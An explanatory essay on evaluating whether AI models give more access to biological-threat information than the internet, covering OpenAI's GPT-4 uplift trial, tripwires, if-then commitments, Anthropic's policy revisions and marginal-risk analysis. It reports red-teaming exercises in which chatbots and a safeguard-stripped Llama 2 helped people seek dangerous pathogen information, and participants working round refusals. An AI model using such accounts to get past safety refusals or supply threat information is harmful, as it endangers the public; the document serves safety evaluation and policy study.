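# Biorisk evaluations as tripwires: testing whether an AI model gives more access to threat information than the internet

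## The question and the 2024 study that first tested it

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) aimed to determine, with reasonable confidence, whether an AI model could increase people's access to information about biological threats, compared with what they can already find on the internet. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, hoped that such a test could serve as a "tripwire", a signal that a model calls for caution and further testing. Its first results, published on 31 January 2024, were for GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary prose.

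GPT-4 was then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available. Frontier models have improved a great deal since, and the worry has grown with them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices (people with little or no laboratory training) to develop biological weapons. The GPT-4 study's findings were much milder, but its comparison is simple enough to examine piece by piece.

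### Evaluation, uplift and the two arms

An evaluation is any systematic assessment of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), developers rely mainly on three methods to assess misuse: automated tests of the model; red-teaming, in which specialists act as adversaries and try to get dangerous material from it; and human uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who do not.

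By 2023, red-teamers at several organisations, including OpenAI, had got models to share information relevant to biological threats. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes one such exercise, which Soice and colleagues ran in 2023. Three small groups of students with no scientific training tested how far chatbots could help them plan an attack, and the organisers concluded that language models would put dangerous pathogens within reach of people with little or no laboratory training. But no group attempted the task with only a search engine, so nobody could say how much of the help came from the chatbots. Red-team exercises tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out, and reports on them rarely include a measure of what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search.

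Such reports lack a measure of uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as how much the model increases a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack beyond what public tools alone allow. OpenAI applied the word to experts as well. To measure uplift in a trial, researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment arm, which has access to the model, or a control arm, which does not. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and the uplift is the treatment arm's average score minus the control arm's. Assignment is random, so apart from chance differences, the arms differ only in their access to the model.

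*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 attempt to set standards for such trials, recommends the term "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement, when access to AI may leave performance unchanged or make it worse. The objection is reasonable in biology, since language models sometimes invent facts and references, and a participant who follows a false lead may give a poorer answer. "Uplift" remains in use, and is best understood as a number that can be zero or negative.

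### Known threats and new ones

A model could add to biological risk in two ways, and OpenAI tested for only one of them. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes them by type of tool. It argues that language models mainly lower barriers by making existing knowledge available to more people. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or other biological agents, mainly raise the ceiling of harm, because they could let a sophisticated group make something worse than anything that exists now. Together, the two types of tool could make that greater harm possible for many more people.

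Sandbrink gave three reasons why a language model could lower barriers that a search engine does not. A model can combine information scattered across many sources, explain complicated material at a level a non-expert can follow, and bring up things the user did not know to ask about. He treated these as potential effects, and called it "an open question" whether the models of 2023 actually taught such material better than a search engine. He called for carefully designed studies to measure uplift compared with using the internet.

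OpenAI cited Sandbrink and focused on access to threat information. It reasoned that current models are strongest at synthesising existing written information, so easier access to known threats is the most immediate risk. It also thought it unlikely that a model would help to create new threats before it could speed up the search for information about old ones. This ordering still has support from Harvard's Belfer Center, which also places the lowering of barriers first among near-term risks. But it is a judgement, and the GPT-4 study contains no evidence for or against it, because none of the study's tasks tested the creation of anything new.

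### Who took part and what they did

One earlier study, by the American policy research organisation RAND, had made a comparison with the internet. Its 45 participants planned attacks in teams, with or without a language model. Peppin and colleagues report that the teams with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI recruited 100 participants, who worked alone on short research tasks. To OpenAI's knowledge, this was the largest human evaluation so far of AI's effect on access to biorisk information.

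Fifty of the participants were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty were at student level and had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomised each group separately into control and treatment arms of about 25 people each. Participants in the control arms could use what they already knew and anything on the internet, including databases, articles and search engines, but would be disqualified for using generative AI. Those in the treatment arms could use the same resources and GPT-4.

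OpenAI used human participants instead of an automated test because a person can reword a question, notice a mistake and follow up, as a malicious user would. It also wanted to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. As part of this, participants learned how to prompt a model well and where models tend to go wrong, and they had time to practise and to question the facilitators.

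The study divided the making of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one task for each stage. Every participant attempted all five tasks in random order, so that practice with the web or the model would not favour the later stages.

Each task concerned a different process and a different biological agent, to limit information hazard, the harm that can come from spreading knowledge even when everyone involved means well. A study that pays people to research how a biological attack might work could otherwise leave a hundred people with a complete plan. Because the five tasks were unrelated, combining the answers would not give a participant a recipe for any particular weapon. This also meant the study could not test whether a model helps someone join the stages into one workable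 plan, which is arguably where a novice most needs help.

The same concern led OpenAI to admit only US citizens and permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check, and to require all of them to sign confidentiality agreements and take training in handling sensitive research. It deliberately kept the number of participants small, because every repetition of the test, by OpenAI or another developer, exposes a new group of people to the material. It also withheld the list of tasks and the full marking scheme, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tasks were too easy, too hard or irrelevant. They have to trust Gryphon Scientific, which designed the tasks, wrote the marking scheme and supplied the marker. Peppin and colleagues noticed that the same firm was involved in three of the four studies they compared, including RAND's and an assessment by the AI company Anthropic, so agreement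 between those studies is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams.

### Two versions of GPT-4

The students in the treatment arm used a version of GPT-4 close to the public one, with safeguards that made it refuse many dangerous questions. The experts used a research-only version that answered such questions directly. Developers keep this kind of model, called a safeguards-off variant, for testing, so that refusals do not hide the information the model can provide.

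OpenAI gave only the experts access to the variant, for security reasons. The experts worked at a secure site where staff took their phones and proctors watched their screens, and the variant was available only during the experiment. Giving it to the experts also helped because very few of them used language models every day, compared with about half of the students, and with the variant they did not need to know tricks for getting past refusals.

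The experts and students who had GPT-4 are hard to compare, though, because they differed in both training and model version. The experts used an unrestricted, research-only version, while the students used the public one. If the experts gained more, that could be because they asked better questions or because their model answered more of them. OpenAI counted refusals in two ways, with different results. A search for typical wording found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. A classifier built on GPT-4 found 28 responses with a refusal or a technical error among the students and 17 among the experts. The versions also differed in style. In a small sample of conversations, the research-only model wrote longer lists, gave more figures and was more likely to cite sources, some of which did not exist.

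### Scores and results

OpenAI used five measures: accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken, and the participant's rating of the task's difficulty. Accuracy, scored from 1 to 10, measured whether an answer contained all the key steps. Completeness, scored on the same scale, measured whether it contained the details needed to carry out those steps. Innovation measured whether it took a new approach.

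A virologist from Gryphon Scientific with more than ten years' experience in assessing such threats marked the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation, and a second outside expert confirmed the marks. Neither knew whether an answer came from someone with GPT-4. An automated grader served as a third check. A participant who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps that depended on it. This is realistic, because an early error in a laboratory spoils whatever follows, but it also means that one reminder from a model at the right moment could be worth several points.

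| Measure | Experts, with the safeguards-off variant | Students, with standard GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1–10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (1–10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation (1–10) | no upward trend; low scores in both arms | no upward trend; low scores in both arms |
| Time taken | no saving | no saving |
| Self-rated difficulty | no significant difference | no significant difference |

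The figures for accuracy and completeness are average differences between the treatment and control arms. A gain of 0.88 is a little under a tenth of the scale's range, and 0.25 is under 3% of it. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Still, accuracy was higher with GPT-4 on almost every task for both students and experts. On two tasks, magnification and formulation, the students with GPT-4 did as well as the experts who had only the internet.

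The gain in completeness is the more doubtful of the two. People with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers, and OpenAI suggested that this was because a language model writes everything out, while someone working from web pages may find a detail they think is important and still not write it down. If so, part of the gain came from people writing more rather than finding more.

Tasks took roughly 20 to 30 minutes each, with or without GPT-4. People who had the model opened fewer web pages per question, so it replaced some of their searching but didn't make them faster. They didn't have to use it, and a small but noticeable share either never consulted it or consulted nothing else. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering people GPT-4, whether or not they used it. OpenAI accepted that this may understate what the model can do for a willing user, but considered it realistic because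 a real attacker might also ignore a useful tool.

### "At most a mild uplift"

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of biological threat creation, and that the uplift was too small to be conclusive. Later accounts differ in how they describe this result. Peppin and colleagues list the study in their table as finding no statistically significant uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), when it announced a follow-up with OpenAI that July, wrote that GPT-4 had provided a mild uplift, and dropped the "at most". Both descriptions have a basis in the same numbers. OpenAI's own discussion falls between the two. It took the results to indicate that the research-only model *may* help experts find information about biological threats, but said it did not know whether an increase of that size would matter in practice.

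The result also applies only to one model in one configuration. The GPT-4 in the trial could not browse the web or run data analysis, because OpenAI had switched those tools off for security. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* called the results preliminary at best for this reason, which seems right, since such tools are a large part of what makes a model useful for research. OpenAI did not expect the finding to last. It wrote that future systems might offer sizable benefits to malicious actors, and by June 2025 its executives expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk class in the company's own safety framework (Fortune, 2025).

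OpenAI listed other limits, some more serious than others. Participants had a single five-hour session, far less time than a determined attacker would have. The limit probably made little difference to most of them on tasks of this length, because only two of the hundred failed to finish and the median participant needed little more than three hours. The student group is a bigger problem because it was a poor stand-in for novices. Its median age was 25, and its members were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from the group's results. The students also spent a fair amount of time trying to get round GPT-4's refusals, which may have lowered their scores. Everyone worked alone, although groups have carried out some past attacks.

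Most of these flaws, including the lack of tools, the refusals and the participants who didn't use GPT-4, would make the model look weaker than it was. The main exception is that people with a model tend to write more, which would make it look stronger. So the averages reflect how these participants used GPT-4, an early model, more than the most anyone could have got out of it.

The study was also limited because every task ended in a written answer and participants did no laboratory work. OpenAI stated that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and that the physical work may be a substantial obstacle, especially for people with a student's experience.

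Dangerous material was easier to find online than OpenAI had expected, which may be the most useful result of the exercise. The participants' search histories showed that this material included detailed technical papers on quite dangerous agents. A model has less to add when the control group can already find so much. Because bioterrorism has nevertheless been rare, OpenAI inferred that the main obstacle is more likely to be a lack of laboratory access, or of training in fields such as microbiology, than a lack of information. If laboratories that run experiments ordered over the internet became common, the same information would be more useful to the person who found it, even if the models stayed the same.

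## What makes an evaluation a tripwire

In AI safety, a tripwire is a test result, chosen in advance, that triggers further testing or stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. OpenAI hoped its GPT-4 study could serve as a tripwire, but even a carefully run study can't do that until the developer has decided how it will respond to the result.

To use an evaluation as a tripwire, a developer needs a condition it can measure, such as a score or a gap between the treatment and control arms. It must choose this condition before running the test, because afterwards it would be easy to pick one that the model happened not to meet. The condition must be set below the dangerous level of ability, so that there is time to respond. The developer must also specify what action it will take if the condition is met, such as a longer trial, a review by outside experts, new safeguards or a delay.

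A tripwire does not require anyone to know how likely an attack is, which is its main difference from a risk estimate. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of government guidance with company policies by the think tank IAPS, tentatively proposes thresholds that do depend on such estimates. If a company chose a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, for example, a model would move into a stricter class once the yearly probability of harm, before safeguards, exceeded that figure. To apply the rule to biology, the company would have to estimate how many people want to carry out an attack, how many of them could get the materials, and how much the model would improve their chances. With a tripwire, the company needs only the model's score. However, a model that reaches the trigger may turn out to be harmless, and the score alone cannot show whether it is.

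A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Developers cannot safely measure that ability directly, so they set a tripwire at an observable result that a model should reach earlier. A score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions for comparing models, can serve as a tripwire only if the developer commits to act when a model reaches it, for example at 70%. A developer whose model reaches a tripwire may continue once it has done the agreed testing or added the agreed safeguards, whereas a ban on a type of model applies whatever precautions the developer takes.

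### If-then commitments

Tripwires belong to a wider kind of promise that Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls an if-then commitment. The developer promises that if a model has a certain ability, it will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky, who wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic described its safety levels as having an "if-then" structure that same year. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through his spouse, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies whose policies he discusses.

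Tripwires appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous abilities next year will expect the safeguards to follow soon, while someone who thinks such abilities are decades away, or will never come, can expect the commitment to require little more than the tests.

In a biological and chemical example, Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant training. A model has the dangerous ability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The developer could release such a model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained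 model, so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not do both should not release the model or even keep it.

This conditional rule comes close to a ban for developers who publish their models' weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Karnofsky sees a case for never publishing the weights of a model with this ability, though he leaves the question open because open models also have large benefits.

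Three months later, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, considered which abilities deserve such a commitment. He looked for abilities with a plausible route to harm and very high potential damage, meaning a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult, because a company can adopt easy ones straight away without an elaborate promise. Finally, the ability had to be one that might appear fairly soon and be described precisely enough for people to design a test around it. The novice with an AI adviser came first among his six candidates. He called the list a sketch and said further analysis might remove items or add others.

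Karnofsky uses "tripwire" for the dangerous ability itself, which company policies tend to treat as a capability threshold, while OpenAI used the word for a test. The two need separate names because the tests in use never measure the ability directly. Measuring it directly would require an impossible experiment, in which researchers would give determined people with no relevant training some basic equipment, public sources and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group.

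Researchers can approximate this experiment more or less closely, depending on their time and money. They could set laboratory tasks that match the difficulty of the hardest steps but use a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert advise participants by text chat, standing in for a future model. This would show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and the chat records could supply questions for quick automated tests. It would also check an assumption behind the worry, that a remote adviser can make up for a novice's lack of training. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about biology, and most tests in 2024 were roughly of this type.

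If a model fails easy tests like these, which ask basic questions about biology, it is very unlikely to be able to coach a novice through months of laboratory work. But a model that passes may still be a poor coach, so the developer learns little from a pass. Karnofsky pointed out that such tests were good enough while models did badly on them, but would stop being good enough as models improved.

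Karnofsky's remedy was the "limit eval", the hardest test that researchers could in principle run and use within a year or so. In the novice example, it would test whether a model can guide an amateur through all of a safe task that is as difficult as making the weapon. Researchers could then build tests that are easier to run around skills that the limit eval requires. A model that passed the limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but researchers would have no harder test to run. Karnofsky argued that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability.

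### Two doubtful cases

The GPT-4 study is a useful test of the definition because it had a cut-off but no clear action attached to it. OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a level for "increased concern" and counted how many participants in each arm reached it. On almost every task, more people reached it with GPT-4 than without, although the differences were not statistically significant. Even if the numbers had been twice as large, a reader couldn't have told from the cut-off whether OpenAI ought to run a bigger trial, add safeguards or carry on. OpenAI did not know what size of effect would matter, so it had little basis for choosing a response. The study was a measurement that could become a tripwire, and OpenAI called it only a "potential" one.

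A tripwire can trigger a modest action that doesn't stop a release by itself. For example, Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude 3 models, in which the company said it had deliberately set a low bar for its misuse tests. If a model reached that bar, Anthropic would consult experts and review transcripts at length to find out whether the risk was real or the bar was too cautious.

If a developer raises a trigger above its model's score after the model exceeds it, the test is worthless, because no result would have led to action. But a rule against all changes would be too strict, because a first guess at a trigger is likely to be wrong. Anthropic (2023) addressed this in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. If a model reached a trigger before the next set of safeguards was ready, Anthropic would pause training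 and study the risk. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, but it had to amend the policy, with its board's approval, before resuming training. The trigger could therefore change only after it had caused a pause and a review.

Some revisions are harder to judge. In October 2024, Anthropic turned a threshold for autonomous abilities into a "checkpoint", according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model more and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer automatically have to apply them. The company had come to think that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not call for those safeguards. It may well be right, but outsiders can tell whether it was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment only if they know how close its models were to the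 old threshold when it changed the rule.

### How far short of danger

An invented example shows how to place a trigger. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60. Scores rise by 3 points a month, the developer tests every 4 months, and its elicitation may miss up to 5 points of what the model can really do. The trigger has to leave room for both the growth between tests and the points that a test may miss:

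60 − (3 × 4) − 5 = 43

For example, a model that scores 42.9 is just below the trigger of 43, but it might have scored 47.9 with better prompting. Four months later it has gained 12 points, so its full ability is 59.9. It scores at least 54.9 on the next test, well over the trigger, and the developer responds with almost no margin left. This assumes that the developer can stop training or turn on the safeguards immediately. If the safeguards took two more months to build while the model kept improving, the trigger would have to be 6 points lower, at 37.

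Now suppose progress doubles to 6 points a month and nobody changes the plan. A model that scored just below the trigger passes 60 after about two months. The developer doesn't find out for another two months, and by then the model's full ability is nearly 72. The developer can restore the margin by lowering the trigger or testing more often.

| Plan | Rise per month | Months between tests | Trigger | Full ability at the next test, if the model just missed the trigger |
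|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | 43 | just under 60 |
| Progress doubles, plan unchanged | 6 | 4 | 43 | just under 72 |
| Lower trigger | 6 | 4 | 31 | just under 60 |
| More frequent tests | 6 | 2 | 43 | just under 60 |

A lower trigger will lead to extra testing for a larger number of harmless models. Testing more often is easy with automated questions, but a trial with human participants takes months to organise.

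Anthropic's 2023 policy included a margin of this kind, measured in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase and aim to set the trigger a factor of six below the level of concern. A model that narrowly missed the trigger would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 below that level at the next test, which left some room for training to continue while the tests ran. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and new tools.

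Scheduling tests by compute has an advantage over the calendar in the invented example, because the next test automatically comes sooner when compute grows faster. But Anthropic still had to know how much more compute would take a model from a given test result to a dangerous ability. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold margin and asked instead for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise size of the buffer confidently. It also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

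The same revision removed Anthropic's pre-specified tests. The company would instead make a positive case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. It made this change because fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In July 2026 its policy still had capability thresholds, but Anthropic wrote that it could not give much detail in advance about which evaluations would show that a model had passed them. Under the strict definition, these thresholds no longer have tripwires. Anthropic can now use better evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to say that a particular result obliged the company to act.

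### The argument for tripwires and its weak points

The case for relying on tripwires rests on four premises:

1. The dangerous ability appears before anyone uses it to do harm.
2. A developer can detect the ability by testing the model before release.
3. The trigger lies below the dangerous level.
4. Someone acts when a model reaches the trigger.

If all four are true, the developer has time to prevent the harm. If one is false, the others don't help much.

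A model must have a dangerous ability before anyone can misuse it, but developers may be watching for the wrong ability. Karnofsky's example is step-by-step advice on laboratory work, and he notes that a model might instead help an attacker with overall strategy. He also accepts that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of. He replies that many different threats call for the same safeguards. For example, weights that are well protected against theft are protected whatever the thief plans to do with them. This is a good reason to have the safeguards but a weaker defence of the tripwire, because developers who test for the wrong ability might never put them in place.

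Detection before release is harder to defend. Testers learn only what they managed to get from a model, and someone with better prompts, further training or new tools may later get more. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could place a true upper limit on what a model can do, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out a dangerous ability. Developers can reduce the problem by giving skilled testers enough time, testing a version without safeguards and leaving a safety margin for what the testers miss. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would stop supplying a model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risk if it discovered a mistake after release. That can work when the model stays on the company's own computers, but not when its weights have been published, because nobody can recall them.

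A second difficulty has since appeared because models now do well on tests. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer use such tests to argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Karnofsky's limit eval has the same timing problem if it takes most of a year. Anthropic put the safeguards in place without waiting for certainty. This protects people if the models have the ability, but the decision then rests on failing to rule the ability out rather than on detecting it.

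The invented example assumed that danger begins at 60. Nobody has established the corresponding number for a real test, so any margin set below it is a guess. Models also come in discrete sizes, so a new one could jump from well below the trigger to above the dangerous level. Anthropic planned to catch such jumps by testing large models partway through training. The uncertainty about the dangerous level matters less when the test covers something much easier than the dangerous task, because the trigger will then be low enough almost wherever the danger starts. The assumption that the trigger sits below the dangerous level was therefore fairly safe while models failed easy tests. Once models pass those, a developer has to find harder tests that are still much easier than the dangerous task, and these are slow and expensive.

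Whether anyone acts on a tripwire depends mostly on how expensive it is to act. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that one of Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026 was that the company has an incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold when doing so brings very expensive safeguards or a pause. The earlier versions also had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Karnofsky, who led that rewrite, had defended escape clauses in 2024 as a way to keep careless developers from gaining an advantage, and had warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing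 towards large commercial opportunities.

A tripwire need not lead to a pause. In biology, the usual response is to add stricter safeguards, which burdens a company less. Anthropic says that its earlier policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and that it could put the stricter safeguards in place at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but it is some evidence that companies act when the burden is manageable. There is much less reason to expect a company to act alone when doing so would put it behind its rivals. Anthropic's present policy still provides for delay when the company has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety. Both provisions apply only to models far more capable than the novice example requires.

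Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and on balance they prefer that it admit this openly rather than make a promise it would not keep. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. Karnofsky's longer-term answer was outside auditors and regulation, so that a company that stood to lose by acting would not be the only one deciding whether its model had reached the trigger.

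## Why the comparison is with the internet, and which internet

A chatbot's correct answer to a dangerous question adds no danger if the person asking could have found the same answer with a search engine. The GPT-4 study therefore had a control arm without the model, and OpenAI made comparing the two groups one of the study's three design principles. Researchers call this comparison counterfactual because it shows what similar people would have done without the model.

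The internet has changed a great deal since OpenAI ran its study. Search engines now show AI summaries above the links, and anyone can download a capable model. Researchers therefore have to decide which version of the internet to compare a model with, and that choice can determine whether the model appears to add a lot of access to threat information or only a little.

### Two demonstrations without a control group

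Two exercises at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 show what researchers miss without a control group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, in which groups of untrained students each had one hour and a choice of chatbots that included GPT-4. The paper's findings come from what the groups reported at the end. Soice and colleagues called this a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment, and published it because they found the results worrying enough to need a response.

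Soice and colleagues' own account gives reasons to doubt how much the chatbots contributed. The students could use search engines on their personal devices throughout. The documents the chatbots pointed them to were public, and an expert would have picked the same ones. The students had no time to ask a chatbot to take them through a laboratory procedure, but Soice and colleagues thought there was little need because the published instructions were so detailed. If so, the chatbots mainly led beginners to the right documents quickly. That could help an attacker, but the exercise had no search-only group to show how much.

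Later that year, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. They put their questions to two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. One version still had its safeguards, and developers had retrained the other to answer anything. Participants pretended to have malicious aims and had to make those aims obvious, so that the safeguarded version would behave like a future model with nearly perfect safeguards. The safeguarded version refused almost every such request, and the retrained version nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, nobody had all the information on the researchers' checklist for any route to the virus, although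 one person came very close.

This exercise compared a model with safeguards to the same model without them. That comparison suits the paper's main argument, that safeguards offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights. But it doesn't show how much the unrestricted model added to what participants could find on the web, which they also searched. One participant said the models mostly gave a good starting point for searching online, even though the papers they named were often fake. The researchers found that the unrestricted model could lead a user through the easiest route in about half an hour, but only if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. Beginners often can't, and participants lost considerable time to false answers.

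Gopal and colleagues expected the objection that all of this was already online, and replied that they had never claimed the model gave people information they could not get elsewhere. People often ask chatbots for things they could look up, because a chatbot explains them simply and saves opening a dozen pages. They argued that ease and the impression that a plan is feasible both affect behaviour. Someone who would never spend a month reading journals might spend an evening with a chatbot. This argument is reasonable, but it is also a prediction that people with a model will get further, or get there sooner, than people with a search engine. The exercise had no control group, so it could not test that prediction.

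### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) presents a method for judging such claims based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools and sources make possible. The analyst first states who might misuse the model and how, then describes how serious that threat already is without the model and what already protects people against it. Next, the analyst presents evidence that the model makes the threat worse, explains how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

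Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier papers, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Their biological case was the paper by Gopal and colleagues, which they credited with describing the threat clearly and giving a partial account of existing defences. But it did not discuss how someone might attempt such an attack without a language model, make any comparison with information on the internet, or give evidence that the new defences it proposed would work.

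Several people who co-wrote this critique worked for organisations that publish open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, and so had an interest in a demanding standard of proof. Still, the standard seems fair, and they were careful about what follows from it. A paper with a gap in its analysis may still be right, but it is not enough on its own to show that open models have increased the risk. Concluding from the gap that the risk has *not* increased would be equally mistaken.

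Uplift and marginal risk are easy to confuse. Suppose people with a model write much better plans than people without one, but every supplier of the necessary materials checks its customers carefully. The uplift is large, but the marginal risk may be small. If the suppliers stopped checking, the marginal risk would grow even though the model and the uplift stayed the same. A trial with a control arm therefore provides one important part of the analysis that Kapoor and colleagues asked for. The rest has to come from people who study suppliers, laboratories and attackers. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the added risk against the benefits, so even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model.

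### A model that only repeats web pages

The comparison ought to include the time a model saves, even if the model never writes anything that isn't already on a public web page. Suppose a novice needs six weeks to find the right pages, understand them and put them together, but only one week with the model. Someone who checked the model's answers against the web one by one would miss this difference and conclude that the model adds nothing.

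Whether a trial detects any uplift now depends on how long it lasts. If it ends after two weeks, everyone in the treatment arm has finished and nobody in the control arm has. If it lasts ten weeks and nobody gives up, both arms finish with the same final scores. They then differ only in how long they took, which the researchers won't see unless they recorded it.

The time matters most if people give up. Suppose that one in five of those still working on the problem drops out each week. Of 100 people who start, the number who finish is:

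- with the model: 100 × 0.8 = 80
- with a search engine: 100 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 26

The model triples the number of people who get the information, even though it contains no new facts. The drop-out rate in this example is made up, and nobody knows the real rate for would-be attackers. Trials are a poor way to measure it because researchers pay participants to keep going.

Kapoor and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a different kind of misuse. People could make fake intimate images with photo-editing software long before AI, yet they judged that open image models add considerably to the risk, partly because non-experts find them much easier to use. They could also cite real incidents in which people were harmed. Biology has no such record of incidents, so the evidence has to come from trials.

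The argument for a counterfactual comparison still holds in this example, but only if researchers compare what people achieve with a given amount of time and effort. Checking whether a model's sentences also appear online is not enough. The GPT-4 study compared what people achieved, but its tasks were too short for a model to save anyone weeks. Checking the text can also overstate the risk. A model might give excellent advice that appears nowhere online but that a novice can't use, in which case a trial would find no uplift.

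### Keeping AI out of the control arm

An internet-only baseline is the performance of people who may use the web and their own knowledge but no AI model. The rule against AI models is easy to define but has become harder to enforce each year.

In the GPT-4 study, OpenAI relied largely on its rule against using generative AI, including the AI features that search engines had begun to offer. Proctors watched the experts' screens and could enforce the rule. The students' sessions were also proctored, but OpenAI does not explain how anyone checked whether the students used AI.

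A rule of this kind is easier to enforce for five hours than for two months. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers supplied the laptops and phones, and used firewalls on the devices and the network to block AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read forums and social media for research, but could not post, comment, vote, use email or messaging, or study the tasks at home. Before assigning participants to an arm, the researchers gave them all the same four-hour course in using language models, so the difference between the arms reflects access to the models and not the training.

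When Hong and colleagues surveyed participants at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm said they had occasionally used AI for help, in no more than a quarter of the sessions. This makes a model look less useful than it is, because some of the control arm gets the same help as the treatment arm. If a model raises scores by 20 points, and one in ten people in the control arm uses it as fully as the treatment arm does, the control arm's average rises by 2 points and the measured uplift falls to 18. Four people in 76 is about 5%, so even constant use by all four would have reduced the measured uplift by only about a twentieth. Hong and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they left those four out. However, the survey relied on participants admitting that they had broken the rules, so the true number could be higher.

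*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used a lighter method. Participants did tasks on a computer, and those without AI had to search with Google's "Web" tab, which gives links without the AI summary. The study's platform logged every request to a model, but the researchers could not rule out that people used AI elsewhere. They thought this unlikely because most of the people doing the written tasks were on-site staff who were paid by the hour and earned nothing extra for a high score.

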